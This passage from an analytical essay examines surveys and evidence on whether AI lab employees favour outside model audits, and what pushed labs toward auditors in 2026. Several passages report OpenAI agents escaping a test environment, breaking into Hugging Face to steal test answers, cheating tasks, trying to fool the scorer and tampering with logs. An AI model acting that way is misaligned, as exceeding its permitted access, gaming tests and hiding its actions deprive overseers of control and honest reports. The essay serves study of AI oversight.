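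AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. It also criticises the UCL survey for a lower response rate, for reporting no efforts to measure or reduce nonresponse bias, and for leaving out 20% of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, so the exclusion is less serious than it sounds. The criticism about nonresponse is fairer, since the UCL team offered no payment and published no comparison between those who replied and those who didn't. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

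AI Impacts' own experiments show that framing can have a large effect on forecasts. Respondents put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away when asked for the year by which a given probability would be reached, but 34 years away when asked for the probability by a given year. Asking about the automation of every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues report these differences and warn that the forecasts are unreliable.

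The critics are therefore right about the precise dates, and probably about precise probabilities too. Their case is weaker against the broad finding that many researchers take extinction seriously, because three different wordings gave medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. It is weaker still against the 70% figure, because respondents were giving an opinion on priorities rather than a forecast, and they didn't have to assume that superhuman machines are coming. Adding bias to the list of examples should have appealed to people who dislike the focus on extinction, but it made no detectable difference.

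Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In response to the suggestion that this biased the answers, AI Impacts says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. That defence is reasonable, and nobody in this dispute has produced evidence that the funding affected the answers.

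Funders and authors can shape a survey's results without applying any pressure, because they choose its subject. AI Impacts wanted forecasts of advanced AI and its dangers, and most of its questions are about those. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, supported the UCL survey as part of its Public Voices in AI project. That questionnaire compares researchers with the public and asks what role the public should have. Each team drew conclusions that fit its interests. AI Impacts stressed how many researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, while the UCL team presented the 3% as a "corrective" to such talk.

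For audits, the surveys' choice of subject matters more than any bias in the answers. Thousands of researchers took part, but neither team's published results include a question on whether outsiders should test models before release. Adding one would have taken little effort. AI Impacts already gives many of its questions to random subsets of respondents, and 600 answers to the audit statement from the 2023 expert survey would have been enough to estimate agreement among all its respondents to within about four percentage points.

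## What people working at AI companies answer

Managers would find it harder to dismiss support for audits from their own staff than from outside critics, but there is little evidence about what staff think. The 2023 expert survey appears to be the only published survey that reports how an identifiable group of lab employees answered a question about third-party model audits, and that group had 25 members.

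### Lab staff and outsiders on audits

On the audit statement, Schuett and colleagues report a mean of 1.80 for the 25 lab employees and 1.82 for both the 11 academics and the 11 people in civil society. The 0.02 gap is far smaller than each group's standard error (0.12 or 0.13).

The paper doesn't publish individual answers by sector, but for this statement the sector averages and overall counts fit only one breakdown. Answering "strongly agree" scores two points and "somewhat agree" scores one. The eleven academics averaged 1.82, or 20 points out of a possible 22. Nobody in the survey chose the neutral option, so nine academics strongly agreed and two somewhat agreed. The civil society answers split the same way. The lab employees scored 45 points out of a possible 50, so either five of them somewhat agreed, or two somewhat agreed and one was the survey's only dissenter, whose answer lowered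 the total by three points. Only seven people in the whole survey somewhat agreed, and four of those were academics or in civil society, so the dissenter must have been a lab employee.

| Group | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Somewhat disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Academics | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Civil society | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Other or undisclosed | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The one person who disagreed with audits worked at a lab, but lab employees were also slightly more likely than academics or people in civil society to agree strongly (88% against 82%). The sample is too small for either fact to mean much. If the 25 lab employees were a random sample of similar lab specialists, the 95% Wilson interval for their 96% agreement would be about 80% to 99%.

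The worst-case bounds are much wider because the paper doesn't give the number of lab employees among the 92 people invited. If all 41 people who didn't answer worked at labs and opposed audits, support among the invited lab staff would be 24 out of 66, or 36%. That is very unlikely but possible, so the survey establishes majority support only for the invitation list as a whole, not for the lab staff on it.

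### Where lab staff answered differently

The groups differed more on some other practices. The table shows mean agreement for the practices most relevant to outside scrutiny and a few on how a lab should handle bad news.

| AGI labs should... | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| commission external red teams | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
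| publish the results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| commission third-party governance audits | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
| let researchers from other labs scrutinize models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
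| register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Lab staff were less supportive of involving governments. Their mean score for notifying a state actor before deployment was 0.9 lower than that of academics. They were also less supportive of pausing. By the same arithmetic as before, all 22 academics and civil society respondents agreed with the statement on pausing, and both people who disagreed worked at labs.

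Lab employees may have reasons other than self-interest for doubting a pause, such as uncertainty about who decides what is "sufficiently dangerous", or about whether a pause at one lab helps if the others carry on. They were also the group most in favour of publishing internal risk assessments, which could embarrass their employers, and of letting competitors examine their models. But some may still object to scrutiny that can stop their work. The audit statement left the lab to decide what to do with the auditor's report, so an employee who strongly agreed with it might have opposed an audit that a government could use to block a release.

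None of these differences was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues tested each practice separately and then corrected for the number of tests, because even if the groups held identical views, two or three of 50 comparisons would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance. Under their method, the smallest of the 50 p-values had to be below 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. A comparison between groups of 25 and 11 people will rarely meet that standard, even when a real difference exists. The gaps on pausing and on notifying governments may therefore not be real, but they are reasonable hypotheses to test in a larger survey.

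### Were lab staff more supportive overall?

One of the paper's key findings is that lab staff agreed more with the 50 practices overall than respondents from civil society or academia did. Schuett and colleagues report mean scores of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, with significant gaps between lab staff and each of the other groups (p < 0.001). They suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. If so, insiders would be the keenest reformers, which would matter for the question of pressure on labs. But the finding has at least two problems.

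The significance test treated ratings as if they were people. Schuett and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The largest possible value of U is therefore the number of pairs. By the paper's count there were 25 lab employees and 13 academics, so:

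maximum U = 25 × 13 = 325

The paper reports U = 325,295, which is too high for a test that compared respondents, so the test must have compared individual ratings. A misplaced decimal point can't explain the figure, because 325.295 is also too high and U can only be a whole or half number. Lab staff gave 1,119 ratings, not counting "I don't know", and 13 academics could have given up to 650, which makes more than enough pairs for the reported figure.

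Pooling ratings in this way exaggerates significance because one person's ratings aren't independent of each other. Someone who tends to tick "strongly agree" will do so on dozens of statements, and the test counts each as fresh evidence about the group. A standard correction divides the number of ratings by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. The paper doesn't report *ρ*, but if it were 0.2, with about 45 ratings per person, the design effect would be 1 + 44 × 0.2 = 9.8. The 1,119 lab ratings would then carry as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the standard errors would be about three times as large as the test assumed. A difference that appeared to be six standard errors would be about 1.9, just too small to be significant at the 5% level.

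A sounder test would average each person's ratings and then compare 25 averages with 13. Outsiders can't run it without the unpublished sector data.

The U value for lab staff and civil society, 1,106,715, is too large to have come from the groups the paper names. U can't exceed the number of pairs of ratings, and even if all 25 lab employees and all 13 people in civil society had rated all 50 statements, there would be only 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs. The number could be a misprint, or the authors could have run the test on different groups by mistake.

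The overall means also don't match the paper's own appendix, which lists each group's mean for every practice. Averaging those figures gives a different picture:

| | Lab staff | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean reported in the text | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Average of all 50 practices in the appendix | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Average of the 30 compulsory practices | 1.42 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
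| Average of the 20 optional practices | 1.43 | 1.22 | 1.17 |

On average, lab staff and academics agreed almost equally with the 50 practices. Academics were the most favourable group on the compulsory statements, where skipped questions can't distort the comparison, and lab staff led only on the optional ones. Weighting the lab figures by the number of answers to each statement raises their average to only 1.44, which doesn't explain the 1.54. The appendix tables count 11 academics instead of 13, probably because some people chose more than one sector, but two extra people would have had to disagree with a large share of the practices to lower the academic average to 1.16.

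The mistake is more likely to be in the overall means than in the tables, since the sector figures quoted for individual practices agree with the tables. Until someone with access to the data rechecks the calculation, this survey isn't reliable evidence that lab staff want more safety measures than outsiders do. It still shows that the lab specialists supported the practices about as much as everyone else, and supported audits almost unanimously.

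### Who the 25 were

Twelve of the named respondents listed a lab as their affiliation, eleven of them Google DeepMind. Several were known for work on safety or governance. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, for instance, had written publicly about the strategy of DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Allan Dafoe had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, before moving to DeepMind.

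Such specialists don't represent lab employees in general well. An alignment researcher whose job is to find faults in models may welcome an outside auditor. The survey would have missed engineers responsible for shipping the model on time and salespeople with customers waiting, who might see an audit as a delay.

The paper doesn't break down its results by company, so it doesn't show whether staff at one lab were more favourable than staff at another.

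Lab employees were much less willing than others to have their names published. Judging by the affiliations people gave, 12 of 25 lab employees (48%) agreed, compared with 21 of the other 26 respondents (81%). Names would not have been linked to answers, so the reluctance wasn't about revealing a particular opinion. Some may have feared trouble for taking part, while others may have needed a press office's permission and not asked for it.

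### Other surveys of AI workers

The most promising attempt to survey lab staff since 2023 is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an extended version takes another ten. AIWI plans to publish a report but doesn't seem to have released any results yet.

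AIWI's survey questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns, and which channels they can use. AIWI doesn't list outside audits among the topics. The results could still be relevant, because employees who don't trust internal channels have a reason to want an independent party to examine the models. But their support for audits would be an inference, and some might prefer a better internal channel to an auditor.

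AIWI has to check that respondents work at a lab without finding out who they are. It plans to recruit through channels that give some indication of where people work, ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and look for contradictory answers. These checks should catch casual impostors but probably not former employees, and they can't correct for who chooses to take part. Because the invitation is open, there is also no list of invitees from which to calculate a response rate or worst-case bounds.

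A more widely reported figure comes from Movchan Agency, a commercial agency. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the agency's finding that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The agency also found that 72% would personally support a pause on AI capabilities.

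This is weak evidence about labs. The headline percentages come without a sample size or an explanation of how the agency found its respondents, and "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites. The question also combined three kinds of concern, so the 82% would count someone who said nothing after noticing that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy along with someone who feared a model could help build a weapon. A commercial agency has an interest in results that attract press coverage, although that doesn't make them false.

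If the 82% were accurate for frontier labs, it would suggest that staff have concerns their managers don't hear. That is an argument for outside auditors who can interview staff in confidence, but the figure doesn't measure support for audits. The reported results don't show whether staff would see it as a reason for outside audits.

Researchers at the University of Manchester similarly found that AI engineers know about ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting on what they know. The work covers AI engineers in general rather than lab staff, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings on a broader group.

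Journalists have also gathered staff opinion directly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Sources like these can reveal things that no survey designer would think to ask about. But reporters look for people with something to say, and worried people are more likely to talk. Two dozen worried people could be most of a safety team or a tiny fraction of the staff at two large companies.

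### How fear affects the answers

Lab employees have had good reasons to be careful. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The company apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats more recent firings at OpenAI as a warning about self-policing. Koch founded AIWI, so this isn't a neutral assessment, but the firings could still make employees nervous.

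When staff have to give their names in a survey, fear pushes them towards answers their employer finds acceptable. At a company that has publicly promised outside testing, the safe answer is that labs should commission audits, and a sceptical engineer might give it to avoid looking careless. If the company is lobbying against mandatory audits, it is safer to disagree or say nothing. A named survey could therefore exaggerate support at one lab and understate it at another, even if staff at both held the same views.

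Anonymity reduces that pressure but makes it harder to know who is answering. People with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a whistleblower group's questionnaire than people who are happy with how their employer tests its models. Some frightened employees still won't respond, because a job title and a few details can identify someone on a small team. They might also notice that AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

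Who responds to a survey can change the results a lot, even if everyone answers honestly. At a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 (30%) think its internal safety tests are inadequate. If 10% of these critics and 40% of the other employees respond to a survey with names attached, 30 of the 310 respondents are critics, or about 10%. If 40% of the critics and 10% of the other employees respond to an anonymous survey run by a whistleblower group, 120 of the 190 respondents are critics, or about 63%.

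AIWI examined six people who eventually raised concerns about AI under their own names, in cases that unfolded over years. In one recent twelve-month period, it found 16 cases in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The comparison is rough, since AI companies have grown and reporters now look harder for such stories, but it is consistent with the idea that people speak more readily when they are anonymous and that named statements reflect only part of what staff are willing to say.

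The 2023 survey was partly anonymous, since the researchers who ran it knew whom they had invited but not who gave which answers. The audit statement was also fairly safe to respond to, because it was about what labs in general should do and didn't require anyone to criticize their own employer. Fear probably had little effect on the result of 24 out of 25. It would matter much more for a question such as "Would an outside auditor find serious problems that your company has not disclosed?"

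Researchers have a technique for questions like that, called randomized response. Each respondent privately flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No individual "yes" is incriminating, because the coin might have produced it. If *y* is the share of people who say "yes", the true share is:

*p* = 2*y* − 1

So if 65% say "yes", the estimate is 30%. But the coin adds noise. In this example, the researcher would need roughly four times as many respondents to get the same precision as a direct question would give, which is difficult because lab staff are hard to reach.

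### Answers from the companies themselves

Questionnaires that companies answer officially are a different type of evidence from staff surveys, though the two are easy to confuse. The Future of Life Institute sends AI companies questions about their safety practices and publishes the replies. Each company gives one set of answers, which describes its policy, or what it is willing to say about its policy, but doesn't show whether its staff approve.

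In the July 2025 round on whistleblowing published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI preferred not to answer, while OpenAI pointed to a public policy and xAI said it had a private one. Zhipu declined again, under its new name, Z.ai, in another set of answers the institute published from five companies. Anthropic said its policy wasn't yet public but that it expected to share more soon.

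Companies' official answers are most convincing when they reflect badly on the company. xAI reported that its whistleblowing policy did not explicitly prohibit any of the listed forms of retaliation, which included dismissal and blacklisting. OpenAI acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures, but not reports made internally or to regulators. This matters for surveys of OpenAI's staff because an employee may not know whether answering a questionnaire counts as public disclosure.

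The Future of Life Institute has also asked companies about external safety evaluations before release. It asked those that reported any whether the evaluations came before or after broad internal deployment, meaning widespread use by the company's own staff. One company said its external tests had finished only afterwards. Another said it had done the external evaluations of three abilities beforehand. These answers are more concrete than anything in the staff surveys because they concern what outside testers did. But they don't show whether staff support such tests, since a company might arrange them because its engineers demanded them, a regulator was watching, or a large customer asked.

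Flattering answers need checking against other sources. OpenAI told the Institute that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior management independently and hire outside experts without approval. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the company's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. Both accounts can be accurate, because people with independent powers on paper can still have a conflict of interest. An employee deciding whether to report a problem would want to know about both, but the company's answer includes only the first.

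## Whether staff opinion has moved labs toward outside audits

Outsiders examine AI labs' models much more often in late 2026 than they did in spring 2023, when nearly all the lab specialists in the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured third-party audits. This sequence is weak evidence that staff persuaded their employers, because in the meantime OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and governments began to press the labs.

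### From opinion to pressure

For staff opinion to put pressure on a lab, staff have to want outside audits and managers have to know it. Some staff must also be willing to act if the lab refuses, and their actions must cost the lab something. The public evidence on audits is thin for most of these steps:

| Step | Good evidence would be | What exists for audits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff want audits | Answers from a broad sample of lab employees | Agreement from 24 of 25 lab specialists in 2023 |
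| Managers know it | A petition, internal poll or meeting about audits | A letter to OpenAI's leadership from three researchers it had dismissed |
| Staff would act | Resignations, refusals to work on a launch, donations | Donations from some lab employees to Brundage's institute |
| Refusing would cost the lab | A manager who gives staff opposition as a reason for changing course | Apparently nothing public |

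An invented example shows why the later steps matter so much. A lab has 5,000 employees, and 98% of them favour outside audits. If 1% of those supporters would leave over a refusal, and replacing each one costs $2 million, then refusing costs the lab:

5,000 × 0.98 × 0.01 × $2 million = $98 million

If 98% of staff supported audits and 1% of those supporters would leave over a refusal, refusing would cost $98 million. Managers who cared only about money would therefore refuse audits that cost $150 million in fees and delays. They would also refuse with 70% support, when the cost of refusing would fall to $70 million. But if support were 98% and 2% of supporters would leave, refusing would cost $196 million and the managers would accept audits. Surveys of staff support for audits have not measured how many supporters would act on their view.

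The example is crude because losing three people who know how to run a large training job might hurt a lab more than losing thirty others, and a refusal could also put off recruits or lead to leaks. Managers may also follow staff opinion without any threat, because they respect it.

Few surveys ask AI professionals what they would do about an employer's decision. In the best-known example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals in the United States in 2019 how they would react if their employer took on various projects for the Pentagon. Respondents were more comfortable with humanitarian projects than with battlefield ones, a difference that a general question about "military work" would have missed.

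Researchers could adapt this method to audits by describing a lab that cancels an outside audit to meet a launch date, then asking employees whether they would do nothing, complain to a manager, sign a public letter, refuse to work on the launch, or leave. Nobody seems to have published a survey like this. Employees would still be predicting their own behavior, but their answers would come much closer to measuring pressure on labs than asking whether labs "should" commission audits.

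### What stronger evidence looks like: Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees openly opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and roughly a dozen people resigned.

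That June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff at a meeting that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Gizmodo reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

This is good evidence of pressure. The signers made a specific request to the person who could grant it. Management had defended the contract, so the two sides didn't already agree. Some employees resigned, and an executive then mentioned the backlash when explaining the decision.

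The protest succeeded even though its signers made up less than 5% of the workforce at Google's parent company, which had about 85,000 employees at the time.

But bad press may have worried Google's managers as much as the protest did, although the protest caused much of it. Dropping one fairly small contract also cost little for a company of Google's size. The victory was partly temporary, because Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in 2025.

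### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff at several competing labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It was the largest recent display of lab employees' opinions, but it wasn't about audits. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

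*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces the short statement in full. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

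The signers didn't ask for audits, or for any lab to slow down yet. They came closest to calling for outside scrutiny when they expressed a wish to "strengthen oversight" and mentioned existing work to monitor model releases. Their request would probably require some form of inspection, since nobody could trust an agreed slowdown without checking that every lab was complying. But an inspector can check whether a training run has stopped without judging whether the model is safe, so someone could support that kind of inspection and still see no use for private auditors.

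Some signers added comments more relevant to audits. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about training, internal use of models, risks and safeguards. A signer from Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. The signer was arguing for having the option of slowing down, but the point is also a reason to doubt what an auditor could promise.

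A signature can be better evidence of commitment than a survey answer because colleagues and future employers can see it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, when 1,134 people had signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. The signers held a wider range of jobs than the 2023 survey's respondents, and included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna, who both took part in the 2023 survey, also signed.

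However, employees risk much less by signing a statement that their boss has also signed. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The Google employees who signed the Maven letter were publicly opposing their employer.

Signatures are also a poor way to estimate how many people hold a view. Figures quoted by thezvi put the signers at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The other 96% may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or never seen the statement, so support across the three companies could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. More people signed later, for a total of 1,324 according to the software developer Simon Willison, but that hardly narrows the range. A survey with a "disagree" option and a known list of invitees would be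 more informative, even with far fewer people.

The statement shows that staff at rival labs can organise within weeks of an alarming event, and that managers notice when they do. But it put little pressure on the labs, because the signers addressed their request to the government and did not ask labs to work with outside auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A few months later, outside audits were at the centre of a public dispute. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities, while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

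On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". Two weeks later, Balesni and Korbak gave an interview, which Roose and Newton presented on public radio in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (2026).

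OpenAI and the dismissed employees disagree about why the dismissals happened. Korbak said OpenAI gave the reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company claimed to have lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. Wang was told the reason was access to an executive's email, which Wang said had been left open after a work assignment.

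OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. In its public response, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations.

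Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published the details needed to check its account, though employers often have legal reasons to keep such details private. The researchers have an interest in the explanation that makes them look better. METR, which might know something about the communication, declined to comment to NPR.

The dismissals could make audits less effective whoever is right. An auditor with access to a lab's records still needs employees to explain what the records mean and to mention the ones nobody thought to hand over. Employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to share may answer only the exact question asked, so the auditor would learn less even with the same formal access. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired, which adds to the reasons lab employees already had to stay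 silent.

The case is weak evidence that staff can push a lab towards audits. The researchers made a specific request about outside auditors, and OpenAI publicly restated its commitment. But OpenAI had made that commitment before it dismissed them, and there is no sign that the letter changed a decision. The letter may have made it more embarrassing for the company to break the commitment, though that effect would be hard to detect.

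Staff may have more influence when they work quietly. Koch and two co-authors report Balesni's account of working with OpenAI's executives and board to broker an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. If the account is accurate, one researcher may have achieved more through meetings than a thousand signatures could. Outsiders rarely hear about such influence, so the public record probably understates how much staff matter, by an amount that can't be determined from it.

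### How outside testing changed between 2023 and 2026

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues looked for public plans to commission third-party audits and found one only at OpenAI. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before its release, but such testing was unusual.

Labs then began to write down more of their safety procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first voluntary company policies for evaluating and reducing severe risks to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The policies helped outsiders see what a lab had promised, but a company can follow such a policy by testing its own models.

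OpenAI's outside testing is the easiest to trace. In its report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI listed the testing groups METR and Apollo, along with the US and British government institutes, as outside assessors. METR had tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo had tested it for scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits the government institutes' work with "concrete improvements in our systems".

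Anthropic seems to have gone further in expanding outside evaluators' access. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow. He called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea", according to Koch. Such access would be much closer to the audits that Brundage and colleagues want than the testing most labs had allowed before.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an example of the access outside investigators had shortly before that promise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, or at most 18 person-days on site. They had to make sense of about 1,200 AI agents that had used an unauthorised message board over a week.

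Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. They also tried to tamper with logs. METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it.

But OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators focused mostly on those dates. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited other access. Even an excellent investigator could miss problems that began earlier or continued afterwards. The 2023 audit statement left open who sets the period under review, among other details, and in this case that choice affected what the investigators examined.

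Brundage and colleagues took a similarly mixed view of the whole field, judging that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of non-public information by independent auditors. Labs now use outside testers far more than in 2023, but much of this work would not count as an audit under a strict definition.

The most recent promise covers more companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadlines came from a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force and add to an accord the companies signed in September.

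This is a big change from a single company with a plan. However, the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, a month after they hire the auditors. An auditor could therefore start work before the company has decided what to measure itself against. As of early December, the agreement shows that the six companies are willing to hire auditors, but not that they will give them enough access or act on a bad report.

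### Rival explanations

Most of the events that might explain the labs' recent promises happened within about two months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal writes to OpenAI about limits on the investigation |
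| 12 September | Altman supports more access for outside evaluators |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord |

METR's outside investigation of the security incident clearly would not have happened without the incident. NPR also describes Altman's promise of wider access as a response to safety concerns after the summer's incidents. The same events alarmed staff, so it is hard to say whether managers reacted to the break-in itself or to their employees' alarm, though they probably reacted to both. But the incident can't explain why labs had already been using METR, Apollo and the government institutes for years.

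Government pressure is the best-documented cause of the December deadline, because the companies agreed to the deadline in a meeting with officials. The labs had reason to take those officials seriously. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Losing a flagship product for a few weeks could easily hurt a lab more than a few resignations would.

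Companies can also use an outside report to answer politicians. Representative Casar's office wrote in a letter that OpenAI had cited METR's and Redwood's assessments when replying to questions about the incidents. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. An audit is more useful to a company if it satisfies politicians like Casar, so companies have a reason to accept auditors who seem independent.

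Comparing companies is one way to separate the effects of government pressure and staff opinion. If staff opinion had been the main reason for the December agreement, the companies with the most outspoken employees should have been the most likely to join. The table uses akrolsmir's first-day signature count and the staff numbers that thezvi quotes.

| Company | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | Approximate share of staff | Will hire an auditor by 31 December |
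|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | Yes |
| Google | 191 | 2% | Yes |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Yes |
| Nvidia | 18 at most | No estimate | Yes |
| SpaceX | 18 at most | No estimate | Yes |

The first four companies account for 1,116 of the 1,134 signatures, so Nvidia and SpaceX had at most 18 between them. Yet all six companies accepted the same deadline, which fits an agreement negotiated with the government much better than one that employees forced on each company separately.

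The statement people signed was about the pace of AI development, so the signatures are only a rough guide to how they feel about audits. Staff at some companies may also have been more afraid to sign. Companies could also differ in how seriously they take their auditors, which wouldn't show up until the work begins. Anthropic had both the highest share of signers and, apparently, the earliest plan for wider access. This could be because staff opinion affects the quality of audits, or because Anthropic's founders cared more about safety and hired people who agreed with them.

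Law is a plausible cause of some outside testing. The EU's 2025 code of practice requires independent assessors under certain conditions, and several US states have passed laws on advanced AI. But in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three of those state laws asked labs to agree on a way to pace development, so they evidently didn't think their laws were enough. Companies may also act because they expect stricter laws later. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements. A lab that already works with auditors would find such rules easier to meet and have more say in how regulators write them.

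The evidence on customers is much weaker. A bank or hospital might want an independent report before relying on a model, just as large software buyers often want outside security checks. But contracts and sales negotiations are usually private, so customer demand could have mattered without leaving much public evidence.

These causes can also work together. NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, and that the researcher's warnings then attracted lawmakers' attention. If lawmakers pressed the labs harder as a result, staff opinion affected the labs through the government. But the warnings were about the direction of AI in general, and no lab has publicly connected its plans for auditors to the resignation.

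### Whether staff and managers simply agreed

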